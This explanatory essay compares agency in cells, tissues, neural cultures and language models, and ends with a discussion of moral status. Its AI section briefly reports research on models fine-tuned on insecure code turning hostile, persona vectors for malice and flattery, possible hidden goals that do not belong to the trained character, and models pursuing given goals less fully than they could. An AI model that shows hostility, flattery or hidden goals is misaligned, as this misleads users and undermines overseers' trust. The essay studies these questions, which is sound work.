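Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, argues that larger agents are made of smaller ones. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) begins with a single cell that keeps its internal conditions near the values it needs. Levin calls the difference between actual and ideal conditions stress, and the cell acts to reduce it. The cell has a goal in the engineer's sense, meaning that a feedback loop corrects errors, but Levin doesn't claim that the cell is aware of this goal.

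Levin compares agents by the size of their goals. A system's "cognitive light cone" contains the events in space and time that it can measure, model and try to change. A bacterium's cone covers a tiny volume of liquid for a few minutes, while a person's can include another continent or the next century. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or that the event could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light.

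On this account, cells enlarge their light cones by sharing signals. Many neighbouring cells have gap junctions, channels that directly connect their interiors. A chemical that reaches a cell's surface clearly comes from outside, but an ion that enters through a gap junction is no different from the cell's own. Levin thinks that cells joined in this way can't keep their information separate, so they start to act on what they share. His later paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the process as a regulated fusion of cells, which can also reverse and shrink the boundary of the self.

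The joined cells can pursue a goal that no single cell could register, such as the right length for a leg. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) applies the same idea to people and writes that "all intelligence is collective intelligence". A person's goals and memories belong to the whole, not the cells. On this view, neurons use a faster version of the electrical signalling that other cells use to build and repair bodies.

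### Faces, flatworms and frog cells

Much of Levin's evidence comes from bodies that reach the same form by unusual routes. When experimenters displace a tadpole's eyes and jaws, the organs move along abnormal paths and stop once they have made a largely normal frog face. A kidney tubule usually has about ten cells around its circumference. If researchers make the cells very large, a single cell bends around itself to form a tube of the same diameter.

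Levin also points to decisions that cells make as a group. Certain treatments turn a tadpole's pigment cells into something like melanoma. Chance determines which tadpoles change, but within one tadpole either all the pigment cells convert or none do. If 100 cells each converted independently with a probability of one half, the chance of all or none converting would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. So the cells must influence one another. That alone doesn't make them an agent, because the atoms in a small piece of cooling iron also line up magnetically in a shared direction set by chance.

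An experiment on flatworms suggests that tissue can store a target for its own repair. In 2017, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They then moved the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end, and most of the rest became normal-looking worms. When the researchers later cut up the normal-looking worms without using any drug, about a quarter of the pieces also grew two heads. The worms had retained the effect of the octanol, although nobody had altered their genes.

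Levin interprets this to mean that the cells of a flatworm share a stored plan of the finished body, and that the octanol changed the plan. The experiment supports a lasting change in the tissue's state, but it is less clear that the state represents a body. A light switch also stays where someone put it, and the worms' new state might alter growth at each wound without containing any plan of the whole.

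Xenobots show what cells do outside the body they evolved to build. Levin, the roboticist Josh Bongard and others made these small clusters from frog embryo cells. Skin cells that the team took from an embryo formed balls within days and swam by beating the hair-like cilia on their surface. In 2021 the team reported that xenobots in a dish of loose cells pushed the cells into piles, and that some piles grew into new swimming xenobots. Frogs don't reproduce like this, so natural selection can't have favoured the behaviour itself. But xenobots might make piles simply by moving forward, as a snowplough does. If they were trying to reproduce, they should change how they move when their piles keep falling apart, and the team didn't show that they do.

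In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from cells of this kind. A cell has little freedom inside an embryo, yet cells that researchers have removed can find their way through a maze to nutrients. Newman and colleagues infer that a collective can suppress its cells' agency for as long as the lineage exists without destroying that agency. If so, a neuron in a dish might recover abilities that it didn't use in the brain.

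### Cancer as leaving the collective

Levin sees cancer as the reverse of this joining process. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours goes back to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* cites flatworms and salamanders as evidence, because they have many unspecialised, dividing cells and regenerate well, yet resist cancer. If cancer came only from damaged genes in dividing cells, these animals should be especially prone to it.

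In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin injected frog embryos with genetic instructions for cancer-promoting proteins, and tumour-like growths formed. The voltage across the membranes of the affected cells was abnormally weak before any growth was visible. To test whether the voltage mattered, they gave some embryos instructions for ion channels that restored it, and these embryos developed fewer growths.

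This shows that voltage helps to control the growths, but not that the cells had rejoined a collective. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to a transporter that carries butyrate, a small molecule that can change which genes are active, and a cell could respond to butyrate by itself. They and Chris Fields later disrupted gap junctions in embryos carrying a cancer-promoting gene, and tumours became less common. If gap junctions simply bound cells to the body's goals, disrupting them should have made tumours more common. Long-distance signals clearly matter in these embryos, but cells escaping from a group doesn't fully explain the effect of disrupting them.

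### Whether the cells have goals

Levin and Daniel Dennett defended this way of speaking in *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020), an essay in Aeon. They proposed treating cells and tissues as agents with agendas and admitted that this was risky. An agent in their sense only has to use information to perform tasks, beginning with staying in existence. It need not be conscious or understand anything. In his earlier paper, Levin had argued for keeping such a metaphor if it leads to better prediction and control than its rivals.

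That standard can justify a research programme, but it can't show that a description is literally true. Newman and colleagues warn against confusing three kinds of behaviour that all look purposeful. Some behaviour is physically inevitable, such as embryonic cells sorting by how strongly they stick together. Other behaviour, including embryonic development, follows reliable routines that evolution has shaped. They count behaviour as agency only when the organism could respond to the same situation in more than one way.

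Much of Levin's evidence could therefore belong with the evolved routines. He can fairly reply that a routine that reaches the same face from many starting points has a goal in his sense, but a thermostat also has a goal in that sense. The regeneration experiments are good evidence that cell collectives correct errors on a scale far larger than a cell, but they leave open whether the goal belongs to the cells, the collective or the animal. A regrown leg helps the animal, which feeds the cells, so all of them benefit in a way that a culture doesn't benefit from returning the ball in Pong.

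### Measuring what a whole adds

If a collective is more than its parts, there should be some way to measure the difference. One proposal, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues, is effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records what it does next. Effective information is the average number of bits that the next state provides about the setting:

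EI = average over settings of Σ p(next | setting) log₂ [p(next | setting) / p(next)]

Hoel's standard example has four states. Three of them move at random among themselves, and the fourth always stays as it is. A music player that shuffles three songs, with repeats allowed, and stays off once it is off would behave like this. If we start it equally often in each state, each state is also equally likely to come next, so p(next) is 1/4. The contributions are:

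- for each song, log₂ [(1/3) / (1/4)] = 0.415 bits
- for "off", log₂ [1 / (1/4)] = 2 bits

The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or 0.81 bits. Grouping the songs into one state called "playing" leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarser description has the stronger causal connection because it leaves out the unpredictable choice of song. Hoel calls this causal emergence. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) compares it to the way a good code reduces errors on a noisy line.

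But the gain depends on how often the experimenter tests each state. If the four separate states are tested equally often, three quarters of the tests are songs, but if the two grouped states are tested equally often, only half are "playing". Keeping the original proportions after grouping gives 0.81 bits again. Using "off" half the time and each song one sixth of the time gives 1 bit for the fine description too, so the whole gain in this example comes from testing "off" more often. However, *Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence under every measure of causation tested and under different ways of choosing the settings. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which we learn more from the coarse description but the whole gains no causal power that its parts lack.

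In *Evolution and emergence*, Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021) applied effective information to maps of protein interactions in more than 1,800 species. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that the coarser versions of these maps were less noisy.

### Trained gene networks

*Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, 2025) used a related measure to study learning in 29 computer models of gene networks, in which genes in a cell switch one another on and off. *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (Biswas, Manicka and colleagues, 2021) had predicted that such networks could learn as Pavlov's dogs did. Before this kind of training, one chemical produces a response and another doesn't. After the model has received both together, the second chemical produces the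 response on its own.

The measure that Pigozzi and colleagues used compares how well the whole and its parts predict the future. In Pigozzi and Levin (2026), *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, it has this form:

Φʳ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; whole next)

Here I is the information that one thing carries about another. If a stairway light has two switches, flipping either one always changes the light, and each is equally likely to be up or down, then knowing the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on. Knowing both positions determines whether it is on, which is 1 bit of information, so the subtraction gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

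Pigozzi and colleagues found that training raised the score of the networks based on real biology. They distinguished five patterns in the change, which matched biological categories better than they matched the usual descriptions of network structure. They concluded that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over its parts". Levin receives research funding from a company that hopes to use the learning abilities of molecular networks in medicine.

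The conclusion goes beyond what the score measures. A stairway light gets a positive score but has no goals. The score doesn't measure whether a network maintains itself or whether anything can go well or badly for it. It may not track the memory either, since *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, reports that such memories can be erased without losing the gain in score. All of these networks were simulations.

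Pigozzi and Levin also found high scores in a simulated soup of molecules. Clumps in the soup gained and lost molecules and split when they grew too large. In 73 of 100 runs, the score tended to be higher while a clump was reproducing its own composition, and in 54 of those the link was statistically significant. After each split, Pigozzi and Levin then added or removed whichever molecule raised the score most, and the self-copying compositions lasted longer. But each change also altered the chemistry, so the chemical change, rather than the higher score, could be why they lasted longer. In Pigozzi and Levin (2026), *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, the same kind of score predicted how well computer programs would eventually perform. A measure that applies equally to genes, soups and software may show how closely parts work together, but it can't identify which of them are agents.

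This measure would need care with neural cultures, because a culture whose neurons all burst together could look highly unified on a screen and still score poorly. Suppose two neurons always fire together, and each one's present activity fully predicts what both do next. The pair provides 1 bit about the future, and each neuron provides the same bit. Subtracting the parts from the whole gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The full method avoids counting the shared bit twice, but still gives the pair no credit as a whole.

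### From a culture to a brain in an animal

In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University transplanted brain organoids grown from human cells into newborn rats, in a part of the brain that processes touch. The human neurons grew much larger than similar ones in a dish, formed connections with the rats' own cells, and responded when someone moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers had made the human neurons sensitive to blue light. They trained rats to expect water when the light activated these cells, and after about two weeks the rats licked a spout more often when the light came on.

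The human neurons now helped to control an action, but the goal of getting water was the rat's. The neurons were building blocks of the rat's agency whether or not each one was a small agent. Their new wiring connected them to its whiskers and muscles, so their firing could affect its behavior without a decoder. Licking for water also met a bodily need. In the Pong experiment, software had to provide both the connections and the consequences.

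Sensors and muscles are not enough to turn neurons into an agent. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* points out that combining modules for perception, planning and action doesn't guarantee robust goal-directed behaviour. Animals pursue several competing goals over long periods. A mouse in a pantry, for example, has to weigh food against danger. A neuron culture connected to a camera and a robot arm would have no such conflict to resolve.

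A larger agent doesn't need neurons. *Trichoplax*, a flat sea animal a few millimetres across, has no nervous system. Newman and colleagues describe how it moves and catches prey using rapid contractions and cilia that coordinate somewhat like birds in a flock. Like a neural culture, it is a thin layer of cells, but its movements bring it food.

### Degrees or a threshold

Levin argues that capacities such as memory and goal-directedness evolved from simpler versions, so there is no sharp line between agents and other things. The premise is sound, but gradual changes can have sudden results. Newman and colleagues think that cells could come to act as one gradually, as adding salt to water lowers its freezing point, or abruptly, as a cooling vapour becomes a liquid. They also think that it might be unclear near the transition what the unit is.

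A simple model shows how a sudden change could occur in neural tissue. If a large number of neurons form random links, with an average of c links each, the share S of neurons in the largest connected group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

The largest group contains almost none of the neurons when c is below 1, about 18% when c is 1.1, 58% when c is 1.5 and 80% when c is 2. A few extra links per cell can therefore join many small groups into a single network. The bursts that spread through young cultures as their connections form may reflect a similar change. But a network can be connected without being an agent, as a telephone network is.

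Agency may involve both a threshold and degrees. Tomczyk explains that, for Di Paolo, self-production is all or nothing, while adaptivity comes in degrees. More links might improve a culture's coordination, but adding links alone would not give the culture anything at stake. Making its nutrient supply depend on its score would, and an experimenter could vary how much of the supply depended on the score.

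## The same question for computers and language models

A computer running a language model also consists of parts, and people disagree about which of them, if any, is an agent. A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict text. It takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token, a word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After this first training, companies usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks as a helpful assistant.

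### Six candidates

| Candidate | What it does | Boundary | Activity | Adaptation | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | carries out arithmetic | a factory-made casing | none without power and a program | none | none |
| Stored weights | record what training changed, as billions of numbers | a file | none | none | none |
| Running model | turns text into probabilities for the next token | the limits of one calculation | only when a program calls it | to the text it receives | disputed |
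| Character | speaks in the text, for example as an assistant | unclear, since many conversations can share it | within the text | within a conversation | whatever the text suggests |
| Tool program | calls the model repeatedly, carries out its commands and stores notes | software and access rights | continues until something stops it | through results and notes | the user's |
| Training process | adjusts the weights to raise a score | one training run | continues until the run ends | through the weights | the developers' |

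None of the six candidates meets the conditions for agency on the strict reading, which requires a system to produce its own boundary and norms. On the lenient reading, the best candidate for the agent in the system people use is the tool program together with the model it calls.

Bent would also draw the line there. Bent requires a system to have a lasting, measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and keep a record of its surroundings between interactions. The goal may come from a user. A basic chatbot fails these requirements, but the same model may meet them inside a program that lets it edit files and keep notes. Bent calls this property "agenticness" to avoid any claim about agency in the fuller sense. Bent wrote the requirements with software in mind, and a bacterium would probably fail them because it doesn't plan several steps ahead.

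Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that even the tool program is stable enough to be a normal agent. To call something an agent, they argue, we must be able to identify it and recognise it again later. But a language model keeps no record from one call to the next. It seems to remember a conversation only because a program sends it the earlier text again, and anyone who shortens or rewrites that text changes the record of what the supposed agent has said and done. The same prompt can also produce different answers, and a small change of wording can produce very different ones.

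The randomness isn't a strong objection, since bacteria tumble at random too. The dependence on supplied text is more serious, because a model's "memory" may lie outside the model, in a file that other people control.

### Fixed weights and changing text

In Kenton and colleagues' causal test of trained programs, a policy that no longer changes generally fails, while the training process passes. But training doesn't always adapt. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games played by a program that weighed evidence exactly as probability theory requires. They then used reinforcement learning, which favours actions that earned a reward, and measured how readily the models switched to a new action. The models became more decisive without becoming more stubborn, but only if they already tried the right action sometimes.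 If a model tries the right action once in 1,000 attempts and training compares eight attempts at a time, only about 0.8% of groups (1 − 0.999⁸) contain that action, so the model can't learn it from the other 99.2%.

For a language model, it isn't obvious that fixed weights mean a fixed policy. Its next action depends on

a(t) = f_w(h(t), s(t))

where s is the present situation, h is the text recording earlier situations, actions and results, and w is the weights. If the text shows that an action has stopped working, the same situation can lead to a different action, although w hasn't changed. If we call f_w the policy, the model never adapts. If the policy is the rule that leads from s to a, it can adapt with every new line of text.

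We could also describe a learning mouse as following one fixed rule, and it would still pass the test by following the cheese. So a language model's fixed weights don't settle whether it is an agent. To find out, we have to change what its actions do and see whether its choices improve.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* ranks adaptation by its mechanism. Language models are at the lowest level, where only the context changes. A robot gripper that adjusts its own settings after failed grasps is one level up, and people, who can change how they learn, are at the highest level. A neural culture whose connections change would rank above a language model on this scale, even if the model adapted faster and more successfully.

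### Reversing the rules within a conversation

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the experiment most like reversing the paddle in Pong. The researchers gave models one of four nonsense words at a time, such as "baf" or "teq", and asked for the response "left" or "right". A correct response earned $25 or $5 and a wrong one earned nothing. They then reversed the correct response to every word without notice. After one mistake, a system that treats the words as a set can correct its responses to the other three, while a system that learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

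Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing this kind of inference if accuracy just after the first mistake was clearly above chance. In those sessions, accuracy dropped to almost zero at the switch and recovered on the next trial to about 80% for the models and over 90% for people. The recovery figures are high partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial.

Such sessions were rarer in models than in people. They were more common in commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the open models, and more common in larger open models than in smaller ones. The remaining sessions showed a slow recovery, which would also count under the causal test if the choices ended up fitting the new rule, because the test measures behaviour after it has settled.

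Other experiments give mixed results. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, used two options whose chances of reward changed from time to time, and found that the models adapted rigidly. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It fits the models' choices between two options with a standard learning rule:

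new value = old value + A × (reward − old value)

The learning rate A was between 0.09 and 0.22 when neither option was better, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was. Suppose an option has always paid 1 and now pays nothing. Its estimated value takes five failures to fall below one half if A is 0.15, but only two if A is 0.33. The models also chose the option with the higher estimate almost every time, so early luck could determine which option they kept choosing.

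By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested except DeepSeek did better than people at a card-sorting task. Players had to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changed without notice after enough correct matches. The difference may be because players in the card task are told whether each answer was right, whereas an unrewarded choice between two uncertain options may just be bad luck. The card task is also a well-known psychological test, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

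Some of a language model's adaptation may come from the program around it. In *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024), the rules of a game changed halfway through 20 trials. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 struggled to adapt when the researchers removed the summaries and background information from the prompts. As with an organoid and its training program, a model combined with software that summarises its past may pass a test that the model would fail alone.

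These results change the conclusion about language models, but only for some systems and tasks. The stored weights fail the causal test, but a running model with a record of its actions and their results can pass it. In some tasks, the model passes less reliably than a person does.

### How fully models pursue a given goal

A system that can adapt may still make poor use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

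goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measurements allow, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measurements allow.

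Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and averaging 16 measurements would cut that to 2.5%. All eight models measured each block less often when they had to build something with it than when they only had to measure it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

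Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The cause of the shortfall is also uncertain. Companies may train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving that goal instead of the one in the prompt.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On open grids every move was optimal, but in mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going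 right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these moves would be right by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Changing the internal activity at a single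 layer of the network also did not change the moves, so it isn't yet clear that the model uses the information in these maps to choose them.

The experiment gives better evidence of a goal than the final score alone would, but the goal came from the prompt. The experiment also never changed what a move does. A useful next test would be to make "left" move the model right and see whether the model corrected itself.

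### Characters in a medium

Some writers look for the agent in the text rather than in the model. *Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name Janus, compares a model trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a person does, but they aren't that person and don't share the person's aims. In the same way, a model can continue a story in which one character lies and another finds out, without favouring either. On this view, the characters may behave like agents, and the model is what they run on.

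Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They used the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person who plays fairly has an object in mind from the start, but a model may not have settled on one. If someone reruns the final step, where the model names its object, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the model as keeping many possible characters open, with each new line of text ruling some of them out.

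Work from 2025 supports the claim that models learn characters and not only separate habits. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. This didn't happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from the kind of assistant the examples implied.

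But the medium is less neutral than the laws of physics. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery, and could strengthen or weaken a trait by changing its pattern. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of models playing 275 characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the trained assistant. Conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature tended to move it away from that assistant. Later training thus gives the medium a usual character, but the model can drift from it.

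*The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that this training mainly selects and refines a character the model had already learned to imitate. It leaves open whether the network might also have goals that don't belong to the character. Reinforcement learning makes such goals harder to rule out, because it rewards results whether or not they fit any character in the text the model first learned from.

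### Where the comparison with tissue fails

Brett Kagan describes a neuron culture as a material that processes information, which resembles the view of a language model as a medium. Both can serve different tasks, and neither has to have the aims that people see in its output. But they differ in three ways.

A character is in a language model's weights in a way that the Pong player isn't in the tissue. With another decoder, the same spikes could have controlled a different game. A model's output also needs decoding, but a fixed table turns each token into text, and the model learned to use those tokens from human writing. Its characters' opinions and manner of speaking depend on what it learned.

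Playing a game also changes a neuron culture, so it doesn't return to exactly the state it was in before. But a language model can have a million conversations with the same weights, and an engineer can restart any of those conversations from the same point.

The most important difference between neurons and stored weights is that neurons still maintain themselves and fire when nothing is using them as a medium, while stored weights do nothing. Neurons could therefore be agents in that respect, even if they are only a medium for Pong.

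### The case from biology

Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 definition of minimal agency, applied its conditions to language models with Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency*. They concluded that a model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce itself through its own activity, and the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It only partly meets the requirement to be a source of activity, since it waits for a prompt. They call it a "library-that-talks", but allow that purposes it doesn't have can structure its conversations.

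*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by Johannes Jaeger and colleagues, makes the broader argument that agency isn't a kind of computation. An algorithm starts with a problem that someone has already defined. Before an animal can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters from an unlimited number of sounds, smells and movements. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can do this because they make and maintain themselves, so some things help them to continue and others don't.

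A language model seems to be a counterexample, because nobody tells it which words in a long document matter. Jaeger's side can answer that people wrote the documents and chose the training score using their own sense of what matters. This is a good answer about where the model's standards came from, but it is less convincing about what the model can do now, since a person also learns from others what to pay attention to. The argument excludes present models through its requirement of self-maintenance.

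Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish "agentic" from "agential" systems. Agentic systems, such as language models with tools, give the impression of pursuing goals on their own. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, which at present only organisms do. Ordinary tools are neither. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which kind of system should be called an agent.

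Gardner and Baulin also object that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of what a model computes, and may hide it. One could also say that such words add nothing to a description of a neuron's ions. A description in terms of goals is worth using if it helps to predict behaviour, and the reconstructed maps in the grid experiment did help to explain the model's mistakes. The maps don't show that the model has beliefs in the way people do, but they are a reason not to dismiss the description in advance.

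### The functional reply

People who judge agency by function can accept all these facts about biology and deny that they matter for agency. For them, a system that keeps working towards a goal, chooses its own steps and recovers from setbacks counts as an agent whether or not it builds its own membrane. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* separates autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. A system has autonomy in means if it works out how to reach a goal, even one it didn't choose.

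Current models have a good deal of autonomy in how they pursue a goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes without help half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably.

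A long time horizon is evidence of competence. Duration alone would prove little, since a thermostat can hold its target for decades, but a long task requires many different steps, some of which depend on results that nobody could foresee. A goal usually explains such behaviour far better than a list of rules does. However, METR supplies the tasks, so its measure doesn't show whether a system can choose its own goals.

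An engineer might try to supply what is missing by making a program pay for its own computing, with the computer shutting it down if it earned too little. The program would then have something like a stake in its work, but only in the way a thermostat would if its battery charged only when the room was at the right temperature. Factories would still make the chips and technicians would replace them, whereas a cell builds its own working parts. A system of robots that made and repaired its own computers would be much closer to a cell in this respect, and the self-maintenance account does not require such a system to be made of cells.

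### Neurons and silicon on the same task

If living neurons and a program both play Pong, neither is closer to agency on every criterion.

| Criterion | Neural culture | Trained Pong program | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own boundary | each cell does, the layer doesn't | no | no |
| Starts its own activity | yes | no, a computer has to run it | no, but it can continue for many steps |
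| Adapts if its actions have other effects | untested | not after training | sometimes |
| Keeps what it has learned | for minutes, or hours with training | as long as the file lasts | in stored text |
| A goal explains its behaviour better than a rule | too close to call | too close to call in so simple a game | often, in long tasks |
| Has something at stake | the cells do, but not in the game | no | no |

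The neurons come closer to meeting the biological criteria for agency, and software comes closer on most of the functional ones. A single neuron should therefore rank above the best language model if agency requires self-maintenance, and below it if sustained goal pursuit is enough. There is no good evidence that the neurons and the software differ in whether they have their own goal of returning the ball.

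A body might let a system meet both kinds of criteria. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes cultured neurons as a basis for complex cognition "without much autonomy (at least without a body)". It cites work by Masumori and colleagues, who connected rat neurons to a wheeled robot that learned a navigation task. But the wheels did no more for the cells than the paddle did. In another of the paper's examples, robotic wheels carry a potted plant into the sun, where it grows faster, so the movement serves something the plant already does for itself.

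Suppose engineers replaced the cells in the Pong culture with a chip that turned the same pulses into the same spikes and changed in the same way with use. The paddle would move as before, and every test of behaviour would give the same result. Only the cells' self-maintenance would be lost, and it never depended on the score in the Pong experiment.

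## What agency implies for moral status

Replacing the cells in the Pong culture with a chip would not change the game, but it might matter morally if the cells could feel. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and not only because of what it does for others. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner, whereas slashing a painting wrongs only the owner. Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. A moral agent has duties and deserves blame for breaking them, so a newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

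### Feeling and wanting

The most widely accepted ground for moral status is sentience, which *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. (The DishBrain team used the word for something much weaker.) Suffering makes a being's life worse, which is a direct reason not to cause it. The other main ground is having goals or interests. On this view, a being can be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants, even if it feels nothing.

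Feeling and wanting usually go together in animals, but one can occur without the other. A chess program pursues checkmate, and there is no good evidence that it minds losing. In the other direction, surgical patients have occasionally woken during an operation while a muscle relaxant kept them from moving, and some felt pain. They could still want the pain to stop, so they had not lost all their goals. Tissue might be a more extreme case if it could feel something without being able to do anything. According to *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, a conscious organoid might feel no pain, because the brain has no pain receptors, but it could suffer from sensory deprivation.

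The two grounds are hard to judge separately. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a "Vulcan", a creature that is conscious but never feels pleasure or pain, and argues that killing it would be wrong. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a being that prefers to see blue although seeing blue doesn't feel good. Long and colleagues note that such creatures have both experiences and desires, so our sympathy for them doesn't show which of the two matters. Chalmers thinks a Vulcan would matter even without desires, but that claim is more controversial.

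### When agency might be enough

Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that agency is enough for moral status even without consciousness. They set aside thermostats and simple programs that learn to play noughts and crosses. The agency they have in mind, which they call robust agency, has three levels:

- **Intentional agency**: the system has beliefs, desires and intentions, which together turn what it perceives into what it does.
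- **Reflective agency**: it can also accept or reject its own attitudes, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes.
- **Rational agency**: it can also ask whether its beliefs and actions are justified, and adopt principles to act on.

Different levels of agency support different arguments for moral status. Desires give a being something to gain or lose. Reflection gives it some idea of how others think and feel, so it can care about how they treat each other. Reasoning allows it to make agreements. In Immanuel Kant's ethics, a being deserves respect because it can reason, although some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, base moral status on sentience instead.

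The argument from desires depends on whether a frustrated desire can harm someone who never feels the frustration. Supporters point out that many people think we can harm a dead woman by breaking a promise we made to her while she was alive. But she was conscious when she formed the desire that we keep it, so the example doesn't show that we could harm something that has never felt anything. Desires may also require consciousness. If wanting something has to feel like something, a system without experience has only states that function like desires, and agency is no longer a basis for moral status separate from consciousness.

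Long and colleagues leave these questions open, but they think a realistic chance of moral status is enough to justify modest precautions. They show how to estimate the chance that an AI system is conscious. If there is a 30–50% chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 30–50% chance that the system is conscious if they are, the overall chance is 9–25%. A similar estimate for agency would multiply the chance that robust agency is enough for moral status by the chance that the system has it, which is very low for a neural culture.

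### If a bacterium counted

A bacterium is a minimal agent, but it probably lacks even intentional agency. One sign of a desire is that it leads to different actions when beliefs change. A thirsty rat that learns its water has moved will go to the new place. *E. coli* would probably keep heading for sugar whatever happened when it got there. A neuron that kept its input near a fixed level would be no more flexible than the bacterium. A culture of neurons might be more flexible, but nobody has tested this by reversing the paddle it controls. Even a culture that adjusted would show no sign of reflecting or reasoning.

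Some philosophers would grant the bacterium moral status anyway. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every living organism, conscious or not, has a good of its own and therefore deserves respect. His argument concerns organisms, so it applies less clearly to a neuron, which is ordinarily part of one.

This view is hard to live by because a body contains so many cells. A human body carries about 38 trillion bacteria. If each counted for a trillionth as much as a person, an antibiotic that killed a tenth of them would be as bad as killing nearly four people. We could give each cell a far smaller weight, or refuse to add up such tiny claims, but then the 800,000 neurons in a culture would count for almost nothing too. If neurons had moral status, a surgeon who removed brain tissue to stop a patient's seizures would also be sacrificing millions of beings with moral status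 to help that patient.

If we accepted all this, we would have some reason to feed cultured neurons, to avoid overstimulating them and not to throw them away needlessly, because a neuron's own goals, if it has any, concern its survival. We would have no reason to let the neurons win at Pong, because winning is not one of those goals.

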